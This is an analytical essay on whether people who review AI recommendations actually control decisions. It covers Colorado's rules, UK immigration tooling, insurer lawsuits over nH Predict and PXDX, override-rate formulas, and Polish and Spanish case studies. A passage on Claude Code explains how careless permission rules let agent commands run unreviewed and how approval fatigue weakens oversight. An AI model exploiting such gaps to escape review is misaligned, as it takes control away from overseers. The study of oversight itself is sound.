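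Under Standard 1 the score would count, since a factor doesn't become trivial because another mattered more. Under Standard 2 the company could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role. The law applies only if the factor is more than minor and affects the outcome, so if that argument succeeded, the law would not cover the software even though its score had decided the outcome.

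### The adopted rules

The Department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft dated 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but objected to the presumption. The attorney general adopted the final text on 19 November. It covers more than hiring, and *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that it counts loan servicing and debt collection as financial services.

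*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the parts that matter for hiring. The state presumes that a score or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Staney doesn't mention the August condition that the output be consistent with the outcome, so it is unclear from the newsletter whether the Department dropped it.

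The rules include an example much like our recruiter. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

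According to Staney, the evidence can show that the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, the expertise and the time reasonably necessary to do so. The mention of time, which neither August standard included, addresses the problem of the overloaded manager. Our recruiter's 45 minutes would be good evidence. A colleague who spends three hours on 200 scored applications has 54 seconds for each, and would struggle to show that she had reviewed anything substantial.

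An employer can also point to a decision that was "not consistent with" the output. If this means the decision in dispute, it helps a recruiter who hires the applicant who scored 41, but not one who rejects him. If it extends to earlier decisions, a company could show that its recruiters sometimes depart from the score. That would make it more believable that this recruiter was free to do so, but it wouldn't show whether the score influenced her in this case.

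A presumption matters mainly when nobody has kept records. If the recruiter made no notes and can't remember the interview, the state treats the score as having influenced her, and the company owes the applicant a disclosure. In California she would have to meet the three-part test, but Zweifel-Keegan's account of the rules includes no comparable presumption. Staney thinks few recruiting teams could produce the evidence today, because they have tracked how fast recruiters decide but never how they reach their decisions.

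An easy precaution is for the recruiter to write down her verdict straight after the interview, before she opens the score. Her note is then much better evidence of independence than a record of how long she spent. Standard 1 explicitly named this kind of evidence. According to Crenshaw, the October draft accepted contemporaneous evidence more generally.

### Correlation and causation

The Chamber objected to the words "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argued that they confuse correlation with causation, because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. The more accurate the software and the reviewer are, the more often they agree, so the Chamber thought the rule penalised accuracy. It also feared that companies would see less point in human review if the state discounted it.

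The objection is right that agreement with the AI doesn't show influence. In the two benefits offices, staff working alone would have reached the same answer as the AI on 760 of the 1,000 claims. If they had glanced at the recommendation each time and ignored it, the presumption of influence in the August wording would still have applied to all 760. But dropping only the consistency condition would make the presumption broader, since it would then also apply when the recruiter saw the score and went against it.

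The Chamber wanted to replace the trigger with the factors that now serve as rebuttal evidence, such as authority, understanding and independent review. These factors don't establish causation either, because an expert recruiter with full authority may study an applicant's file and still base the decision on the score. The change would mainly shift the burden of proof to the state, which would have to use records held by the company to show that the review was inadequate.

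A proper human review is the main way to rebut the presumption, so the fear about human review seems overstated. The rule does make undocumented review worth less, and documenting reviews takes time. This is a real expense for a company that makes thousands of decisions a year, and Crenshaw complained that the Department had published no quantitative estimate of it.

The Chamber also asked the state to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, on the grounds that they exercise no discretion. This is reasonable for a rule that rejects anyone without a required licence, because the person who wrote the rule made the decision. It is much less reasonable for a rule that rejects anyone who scores below 50, because the software determines who falls below that threshold, even though a person set it.

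Consumer groups thought the drafts were too lenient. In joint comments, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the proposed rules as a step forward but identified provisions that companies could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding it.

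A good argument for a low threshold is that a rejected applicant can't see any of the relevant evidence. He doesn't know whether the recruiter opened the score before or after the interview, or whether there was a score at all. If the company alone judges that its software had too little influence to count, he gets no notice and so has no reason to question that judgement. Under a low threshold, the company at least has to tell him about the software, so he can ask how it was used.

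The argument is stronger for notices than for the more expensive duties. Telling applicants about the software costs little, so even a slight influence on the decision justifies it. Reviewing a rejection costs more. Staney reports that the adopted rules give a company ten days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete it, without help from AI. Colorado uses one threshold for both duties, although it requires review only to the extent commercially reasonable. Two thresholds would fit the costs better, but companies would then have to measure their software's influence more precisely than most of them can.

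### Enforcement as of December 2026

Colorado's law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but the state can't yet enforce it. The AI company xAI sued over the predecessor law in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. Staney said on 3 December that a court order keeps enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge decides, and that the rules themselves have been adopted but are not yet final.

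Even if the suspension ends, enforcement will be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's duties, and the law gives applicants no new right to sue. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company normally gets sixty days to do so before the attorney general takes action. This grace period doesn't protect companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it ends in 2030. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the Department's work on the law in its first fiscal year, assuming the work would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

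The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that the promise isn't binding and asked for at least twelve months' grace after publication of the final rules. Companies still have reason to keep records in the meantime, because existing discrimination law still applies and, under the new law, using AI is no defence to a claim.

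### One recruiter, three ways of deciding

The recruiter who rejected the applicant with a score of 41 may have reached her decision in one of several ways. He may have interviewed so badly that she would have rejected him whatever his score. It may have been a close call that the score decided. Or she may interview everyone out of courtesy and always follow the score. The table shows the likely result under each test, assuming the SCHUFA ruling also applies to hiring.

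| Test | The interview settled it | The score tipped a close call | The interview was a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" automated | Human decision | Human decision | Automated decision |
| SCHUFA: "draws strongly" | Human decision | Unclear | The score is the decision |
| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Human decision | Probably a human decision | Automated decision |
| California: "substantially replace" | Outside the rules | Outside the rules | Inside the rules |
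| Colorado: "materially influence" | Presumed influence, which the company can probably rebut | Presumed influence, and a rebuttal is open to dispute | Presumed influence, which the company should fail to rebut |

The tests differ most over the close call, where the score changed the outcome and so had control over the decision by the causal test. The GDPR and California's rules don't cover the decision, because the recruiter took a real part in it. Colorado's law comes closest to covering it, but the company might still persuade the attorney general that the score was a minor factor.

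An interview that is only a formality fails all five tests, but it is the hardest of the three cases to prove. The recruiter spent 45 minutes with the applicant, has twenty years' experience and could have hired him. Her calendar, notes and job description might look the same as those of a colleague who makes up her own mind. The difference would show only when an applicant interviewed well but scored badly, and an employer could go a long time without checking what she does in such cases.

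## How workplace rules and habits turn advice into decisions

An organisation can hand control of its decisions to an AI tool without changing who signs them. It can make disagreeing with the tool slow or risky, or leave staff too little time to form their own view. It can also let the tool choose which cases staff see. UK immigration enforcement and American health insurance provide detailed examples, though most of the evidence comes from campaigners, journalists and plaintiffs, and the insurers dispute much of it.

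### Explaining only the departures

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), that recommends what officials should do next about particular migrants. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year using freedom of information law to get documents about it. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, the training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit.

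Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

Suppose an official receives 40 recommendations a day and disagrees with eight. If explaining each rejection takes ten minutes, rejecting all eight takes 80 minutes. If she also has to clear the other 32, she may reject only the two or three she feels surest about.

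Privacy International asks what would stop UK immigration officials with heavy backlogs from rubber-stamping an automated tool's recommendations. The documents it describes don't answer this, because they cover the tool's design but not how often officials reject its recommendations. In August 2025 the group took the matter to the UK's data-protection regulator in its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025).

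Asking officials why they reject a recommendation is useful because their explanations can help developers find where a tool goes wrong. But an official's reasons for accepting a recommendation are informative too, particularly if she can't give any. The Home Office could ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases, so that agreeing with the tool no longer saved an official any work.

### Blame for going against the tool

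A caseworker who rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong has to explain why she thought she knew better. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she can point to the tool. Suppose the first kind of mistake causes her five times as much trouble as the second, and let p be the probability, in her view, that the recommendation is wrong. Rejecting it is the safer choice for her only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 5,

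which means p must be above 5/6, or about 83 percent. She will therefore follow some recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong. If both mistakes caused her the same trouble, she would reject any recommendation she thought more likely wrong than right.

An employer could correct this imbalance by also holding the reviewer responsible when she follows bad advice, but that works only if she had a fair chance of spotting the mistake. TechDispatch borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for people who take the blame for a technological system's failures, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer with no time to read the file can't check more carefully, so penalising her for the tool's mistakes protects the tool's reputation without improving decisions.

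### Targets for agreeing

Managers can also measure agreement and set a target for it. The American company NaviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private, publicly funded health plans mostly for people over 65. Its tool nH Predict compares a patient with six million others in a database and predicts how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. A case manager runs the tool and then either argues for more days or recommends ending payment. One of the company's doctors makes the final decision.

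Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated NaviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, in a 2023 series for the health news site STAT (available on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page). According to internal documents they obtained, case managers had a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the predicted days in 2022, and within less than 1 percent in 2023.

The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. One case manager had 27. If the tool had predicted 17 days for each, the total would have been 459 days, and 1 percent of that is about four and a half days across all 27 patients. One patient who needed another week would have put the case manager over the target, unless others went home earlier than predicted.

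The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence about what happened to people who missed it is weaker, because it comes from three former case managers, two of them anonymous. They told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and even dismissed, for missing the target. They also said their own managers wanted to know what had gone wrong when a patient appealed against the end of payment, which typically added several days to the stay. Amber Lynch, the only one named, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. It is unclear how much the target contributed to her dismissal.

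UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care or giving staff incentives to do so. It says medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's rules. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the target was one of several measures and that managers didn't apply it to individual patients. According to one internal presentation, case managers met the target early in 2023 but drifted above it in the summer.

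In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a NaviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. A NaviHealth doctor had cited the estimate two days before the denial. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The timing suggests that the estimate influenced the decision, but one case can't show what the insurer would have done if the estimate had been 25 days.

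### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals and disciplined staff who deviated from it. The complaint cites the STAT articles for both the target and the discipline, so it doesn't independently confirm either.

The complaint also says the tool has a 90 percent error rate, a figure that news reports often repeat, because the plaintiffs believe that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed on appeal. But patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal tests the company's decision, not the tool's prediction. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the health-insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026) reports that across all Medicare Advantage plans, patients appealed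 about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned roughly 10 percent of all denials, but about 88 percent were never appealed, so the share of wrong denials could be almost anything between 10 and 98 percent.

The judge let two claims against UnitedHealth proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The company's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the question is whether they did. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care after a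 hospital stay.

The same order mentions a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. The rise can't be attributed to the tool alone, because NaviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. Comparing how closely case managers followed the tool before and after each change in the target would be more informative, and the documents the court ordered might make that possible.

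The court has not decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides disputed whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against repaying part of patients' premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Potter reports that Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

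### Too many cases to review

When managers are too overloaded to investigate an adviser's recommendations, they have to approve them, which gives the adviser control, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The health insurer Cigna is an extreme example. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how it handles certain claims for tests and treatments. Cigna keeps a list, known as PXDX, of the procedures it accepts for each diagnosis. A computer flags the claims that don't match the list, and a company doctor signs the denials.

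According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Company records show that they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of 78 full-time doctors over the same two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

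Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

One of Cigna's own presentations gives a rare estimate of the list's effect. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for a particular nerve test without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. The estimate assumed that changing the computer's output would change the outcome of thousands of claims without any doctor taking a different view of a patient. Although it was a forecast rather than a count of actual denials, it is much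 closer to the causal test of authority than the 1.2-second figure is.

If the list reliably identified unnecessary tests, 1.2 seconds would be enough to sign a correct denial, so none of this shows that the denials were wrong. But the list did make mistakes. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it medically necessary. Few patients persist that long, and Cigna expected only 5 percent to appeal.

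Most overloaded reviewers have more than a second per case. The NaviHealth case manager who had 27 patients, and had recently had 40 in one week, said it was impossible to process everything properly. People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem when the agents keep asking for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

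In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola argues that deferring to AI can be a rational response to scarce time and productivity targets. If he is right, managers need to reduce caseloads.

### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the company argued that two of them had no right to sue over PXDX because it hadn't used PXDX to deny their claims. The judge accepted this argument for those two and a third plaintiff, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Their mistake is understandable, because a patient with a denial letter signed by a doctor can't tell whether software produced the denial.

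At the end of March 2025, the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but allowed them to try again, as Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) go forward. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explained that Cigna's rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. As in the UnitedHealth case, the company's description of its own process gave the plaintiffs an argument.

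By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Both sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent other patients by 29 October and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. A second group of patients is suing over PXDX in Connecticut.

### Cases that never reach a person

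A tool that selects cases has some control before anyone reads a recommendation. The Home Office explained how IPIC selects cases to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that handled Privacy International's request for documents. According to the ICO, the tool applies rules to include or exclude records, then suggests which action officials could consider next. The Home Office said this leaves staff more time for casework because they no longer have to search for the next suitable record.

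Suppose such a tool picks 50 people out of 5,000 for possible deportation, and an official rejects 30 of the recommendations. Her 60 percent rejection rate makes her look more independent than she was, because the tool alone determined which 50 people she considered. The tool also presented each case as a yes-or-no question about deportation, so she may not have asked whether looser bail conditions would suit the case better.

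People can also filter which cases reach their colleagues. NaviHealth's doctors made the final decisions on payment, but former case managers said they sometimes didn't dare ask for a longer stay. Because the doctors couldn't grant extensions that nobody requested, a review of only their decisions would miss the effect of the target.

To check what a filter excludes, an organisation has to review some of the excluded cases, for example by mixing a random sample of them into officials' normal work without marking which cases the tool had picked. If officials often wanted to act on the excluded cases, the filter would be deciding cases that they would have decided differently.

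### Losing the skill to disagree

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use a tool get less practice at looking for evidence or working through a problem themselves, and newcomers may never learn to do the task without it.

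The cited evidence is mixed. In one study, experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A busy programmer might take the same shortcuts with a trusted colleague's code, so they don't prove that any skill has faded. Spatola reports more direct evidence from his own research. Tools that simply gave people the answer were associated with greater reliance over time, and that reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors when the tool later gave bad guidance.

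Even this could be a loss of attention, which someone might reverse by deciding to concentrate. To test for lost skill, researchers would have to take the tool away and compare people's performance with their performance before they had it. They would also need a similar group who never used the tool, because the cases may have become harder in the meantime.

The loss matters most for cases the tool gets wrong. Staff in the two benefits offices, working alone, would have correctly decided 70 of the 100 claims the tool got wrong. Suppose that after five years with the tool they would correctly decide only 35. A careful review that begins with the staff member's own verdict would then miss half of the errors it could once have caught. Staff would also disagree with the tool less often, and a manager could easily take this to mean the tool had improved.

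An office that expects its staff to catch a tool's mistakes has to let them practise the task themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend procedures that preserve people's skill in the task, and deciding a few cases each week without the tool would be a simple one. Not every skill is worth keeping, and few offices worry that their accountants have become slower at long division.

### When discouraging departures is justified

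If a tool makes better decisions than staff do, and staff can't tell when it is wrong, every obstacle to overriding it may help. Staff in each of the two benefits offices override 40 recommendations. Suppose both offices start requiring a written justification for each override, and this halves the number of overrides without changing the proportion that are right.

| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Office A | Office B |
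|---|---|---|
| 40 overrides | 936 | 868 |
| 20 overrides | 918 | 884 |
| No overrides | 900 | 900 |

Under the rule, Office A makes 18 fewer correct decisions and Office B makes 16 more. A manager can justify such a rule only if she knows whether her office's overrides improve decisions.

The rule might do better than the table suggests if staff gave up their weakest objections first. Having to write down a reason can show people that their objection is only a hunch. But the rule also discourages people who are short of time or afraid of their manager, and their objections may be good.

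Ross and Herman report that nursing homes had for decades raised their profits by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing Medicare for unnecessary care. Tom Scully, who founded NaviHealth, defended the idea behind the company as a way to root out wasteful spending. In a 2022 paper, executives at the UnitedHealth division that owns NaviHealth reported average savings of more than 20 percent per episode of care. But savings don't show that the decisions were better, because an insurer also saves money by refusing care that patients need.

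A tool can also be good at predicting something other than what staff have to decide. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, based on how long similar patients stayed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias, pointed out that people also leave nursing homes because they can't afford to remain. Under Medicare's rules, staff have to decide whether this patient still needs skilled care. Even if the tool predicted departures better than any case manager, that would not justify requiring a case manager to follow its predicted date for a patient who still can't climb the stairs at home.

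## What override rates show and what they hide

An organisation that suspects its staff of signing whatever an AI tool recommends can start by counting how often they depart from it. The override rate is

o = recommendations overridden ÷ recommendations reviewed.

The override rate is easy to calculate because many offices already store both the recommendation and the final decision. But the rate depends on what the office counts as an override and which recommendations it includes.

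### Choosing what to count

Suppose referees at an unemployment appeals office review 100 AI drafts. They reverse the outcome of 4, change the amount or dates in another 11, rewrite only the reasoning in 35, and sign the remaining 50 unchanged. The override rate is 4 percent if only reversals count, 15 percent if any change to what the claimant receives counts, and 50 percent if every edit counts. The 15 percent figure is the most useful for studying effects on claimants' money, while the 50 percent figure is better evidence that referees read the drafts.

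Some responses to a recommendation are neither an acceptance nor an override. A referee might ask for another payslip, which changes the tool's recommendation, and then accept the new recommendation. An office that compares only the last recommendation with the final decision would record this as agreement, even though her request changed the outcome.

An override rate can change even when people review the same way, because it also depends on how many requests they see. Users of the programming agent Claude Code, for example, can set standing rules that let some commands run without their approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Suppose a user sees 1,000 requests and rejects 30, a rate of 3 percent. If she writes a rule that automatically approves 600 harmless ones, she will reject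 30 of the remaining 400, or 7.5 percent, even though the same commands will run as before.

A careless rule can have the opposite effect. Many users set a rule that allows any program written in a language such as Python, even though such a program could do almost anything. A command they would have rejected then runs without a request for approval, so no override appears in the records.

The rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or actions. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code with an automated check in place of most permission requests, the check blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions. If a typical session had 50 actions and the check blocked one action in each affected session, it blocked about 0.2 percent of actions.

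### One rate, two results

Both benefits offices have an override rate of 4 percent, but Office A gets 93.6 percent of claims right and Office B gets 86.8 percent. The AI alone gets 90 percent right.

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and q the share of overrides that hit a wrong recommendation. For yes-or-no decisions, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so

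share of correct decisions = (1 − e) + o × (2q − 1).

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them reverse a wrong recommendation. In Office A, 38 of 40 overrides (95 percent) did so, and overrides raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. In Office B, only 4 of 40 (10 percent) did, and overrides lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

Office B's staff overrode the AI on 40 claims, and its recommendation was wrong on four of them. One recommendation in ten is wrong overall, so 40 claims picked at random would also include four wrong ones on average. The staff would have done better by following their own first impressions, which are right on 70 (29 percent) of the 240 claims where they differ from the AI's recommendation. Something other than their view of the claim may be prompting their overrides, such as how persistently a claimant complains.

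The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which can make a dangerous habit look good. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software gives 1,000 warnings about drug combinations, and only 50 concern a real danger. A doctor who dismisses every warning has an override rate of 100 percent and is right 95 percent of the time, but all 50 dangerous prescriptions go through. Her habit resembles the disuse of alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described. Although she never defers to the software, she may read its warnings no more carefully than a rubber-stamping caseworker reads the files.

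### How many errors staff can have caught

The override rate becomes more informative when an office also knows how often the tool is wrong. Out of N recommendations, the tool gets e × N wrong and staff override o × N. They can't catch more wrong recommendations than they override in total, so

share of the tool's errors caught ≤ o ÷ e.

Suppose staff override 0.6 percent of recommendations and the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, there are 6 overrides and 100 mistakes, so staff catch at most 6 percent of the mistakes. In the two benefits offices, the override rate is 4 percent and the error rate is 10 percent, so staff could catch at most 40 percent. Office A catches 38 percent and Office B catches 4 percent.

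The limit can prove that a review is failing, but not that it is working. A reviewer who overrides nothing in 1,000 claims has caught none of the tool's mistakes, however long she spent on each file. If o is larger than e, the limit is above 100 percent, and the reviewer could have caught any share of the mistakes, including none.

The override rate and the error rate have to describe the same cases. An error rate from the developer's tests may be too low for the claims a particular office receives, perhaps because the tests left out messy ones. The office also has to count every way staff can correct the tool before a decision takes effect. If they can fix a wrong recommendation by correcting the data and running the tool again, they may catch many errors without any recorded overrides.

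### Disagreements that disappear

A second limit concerns the tool's influence. The blind disagreement rate, d, is the share of cases in which staff who have not seen the recommendation would decide differently from it. They would disagree on d × N cases, but they override only o × N after seeing the advice. Therefore

share of would-be disagreements that disappear ≥ 1 − o ÷ d.

In both benefits offices d is 24 percent, so at least 83 percent (1 − 4/24) of the disagreements disappear once staff see the recommendation. That is at least 200 of the 240 claims on which they would otherwise have decided against the AI.

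The result is a minimum because the person may override the AI on some claims where she would have reached the same decision without seeing its advice. For example, a caseworker might reject a recommendation because its explanation mentions the wrong claimant. If the person overrides the AI only on claims where she would have disagreed with it anyway, the formula gives exactly the reliance level that Guo and colleagues defined, which is how often the final decision follows the AI's advice when the person would have chosen otherwise.

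Such a high figure is strong evidence of de facto authority, but it doesn't show whether the authority is deserved. The table is based on the assumption that staff in both offices override the system only on claims where they would have disagreed with it anyway.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be disagreements when the AI is wrong | 70 | 70 |
| Of these, staff still override | 38 | 4 |
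| Would-be disagreements when the AI is right | 170 | 170 |
| Of these, staff still override | 2 | 36 |

Each office drops 200 objections. Office A drops 32 good ones and 168 bad ones, so following the advice mostly prevents staff mistakes there. Office B drops 66 good ones and 134 bad ones.

A caseworker's objection can also disappear because the tool pointed out something she had missed, or because she looked at the recommendation first and stopped thinking. The override rate is the same either way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own.

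### Estimating the two missing numbers

An office can estimate e by having experts decide a random sample of the tool's cases without seeing its recommendations. Appeals are a poor substitute, as the lawsuit over nH Predict showed. The sample also has to be fairly large. If experts find 20 mistakes in 200 recommendations, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7 to 15 percent. With an override rate of 4 percent, staff could have caught at most 57 percent of the errors if the true rate is 7 percent, and at most 27 percent if it is 15 percent.

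To estimate d, the office can hide the recommendation in a random sample of live cases, let staff decide them, and compare the results afterwards. Staff should have their normal workload. If they spend an extra hour on each of these cases because they know someone will check it, d will reflect more care than staff normally take when they review the tool's advice.

Part of d also comes from inconsistency among staff. Two caseworkers who haven't seen the tool's recommendation will disagree about some claims, and the same caseworker may decide a borderline claim differently from one day to the next. An office can measure this by giving some hidden cases to two caseworkers. If they differ on 15 percent of claims, a tool that disagrees with staff on 24 percent is less of an outlier than it seems.

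An office that can't hide recommendations from its staff can use old records to estimate how often staff and the tool would disagree. In a yes-or-no decision, a person and a tool disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If staff used to get 20 percent of claims wrong and the tool gets 10 percent wrong, they would disagree on between 10 and 30 percent of claims. Even at the low end of that range, an override rate of 4 percent means that 60 percent of the disagreements have disappeared. This assumes that neither the claims nor the skill of the staff has changed since the tool arrived.

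Asking each person to decide before and after seeing the advice gives more detail, though it also changes how they work.

### Job centres in Poland

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a computer program that the country introduced in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The program scored 24 pieces of information from registration and an interview, and a clerk at the job centre could accept or reject the profile. About two thirds of people were given the second profile, which received most of the support. Around 30 percent were given the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice.

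Early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the profile in just under 1 case in 100. If the program put one person in ten in the wrong group, clerks corrected at most about a tenth of its mistakes. If clerks working without the program would have chosen a different group for one person in ten, at least 90 percent of those disagreements did not lead to an override. Both one-in-ten figures are hypothetical, but with so few overrides, it is hard to avoid concluding that clerks let most mistakes and disagreements stand, unless the program was rarely wrong or clerks' own judgments almost always matched its results.

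There is evidence against both explanations. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The country's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Clerks therefore seem to have accepted profiles that many of them had little confidence in. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to a lack of time, and also to fear of trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The Berlin research institute HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's group.

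The national figure also hides how differently job centres used the program. In many places its result was effectively final, while in others the profile was only one part of a wider assessment. If clerks in nine offices out of ten never overrode the program and clerks in the tenth did so for one person in ten, the average would still be 1 percent.

Some influence on the profiles was never recorded as an override. Clerks had to record each person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work as one of 22 options. A clerk who expected an unhelpful profile could choose a different option and then accept the result. Some unemployed people learned to adjust their answers in a similar way after a digital-rights group obtained and published the questions and scoring rules. The 1 percent figure may therefore overstate the program's control in offices where staff adjusted the answers.

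Clerks' reluctance mattered more because the people they profiled couldn't challenge the computer's decision or demand that a human intervene. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that profiling shut many unemployed people out of support programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. After a 2018 Constitutional Court ruling, the government moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

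### Police protection in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by her partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates one of five risk levels. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports, citing a 2014 study, that officers left that level unchanged 95 percent of the time. Eticas, which audits algorithms, infers that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are delegating their judgement to the system.

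The inference depends on how often officers judging without the system would have chosen a higher level. If they would have done so in 6 percent of cases, a 5 percent override rate could mean that they acted on nearly all their disagreements. If they would have done so in 30 percent, at least 83 percent of those disagreements did not lead to an override. Eticas also treats 95 percent of scores as "95% of police officers", which is a different claim, because a few sceptical officers could make most of the changes while many others make none.

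AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise VioGén's risk level by hand, but Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that they can't lower it. An officer who thinks the level is too high therefore has no override to record. The level automatically determines the minimum protection, which ranges from information about support services to a permanent guard.

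Martínez Garay describes one of VioGén's early validation studies, a sample of 407 cases in which the system rated 211 as having no appreciable risk and 196 as having some risk. Over the next three months, there were new complaints against the same man in 20 cases, 3 from the first group and 17 from the second. The other 179 women rated at risk reported nothing further in that time.

Whether a 5 percent override rate is alarming depends on what counts as an error. If all 182 mismatches count, the error rate is 45 percent, and a 5 percent override rate would catch at most 11 percent of errors. But officers could correct only the 3 cases in which the system had missed a danger, or 0.7 percent of the sample. Changing 5 percent of the levels means changing about 20, more than enough to catch all 3.

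Calling the 179 cases errors is also questionable, because police protection may have prevented some attacks. In a later study, 13.6 percent of protected cases led to a new complaint, compared with 38.7 percent of 194 cases that had received no police protection. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the unprotected cases were ones that police had closed and later reopened after a new complaint.

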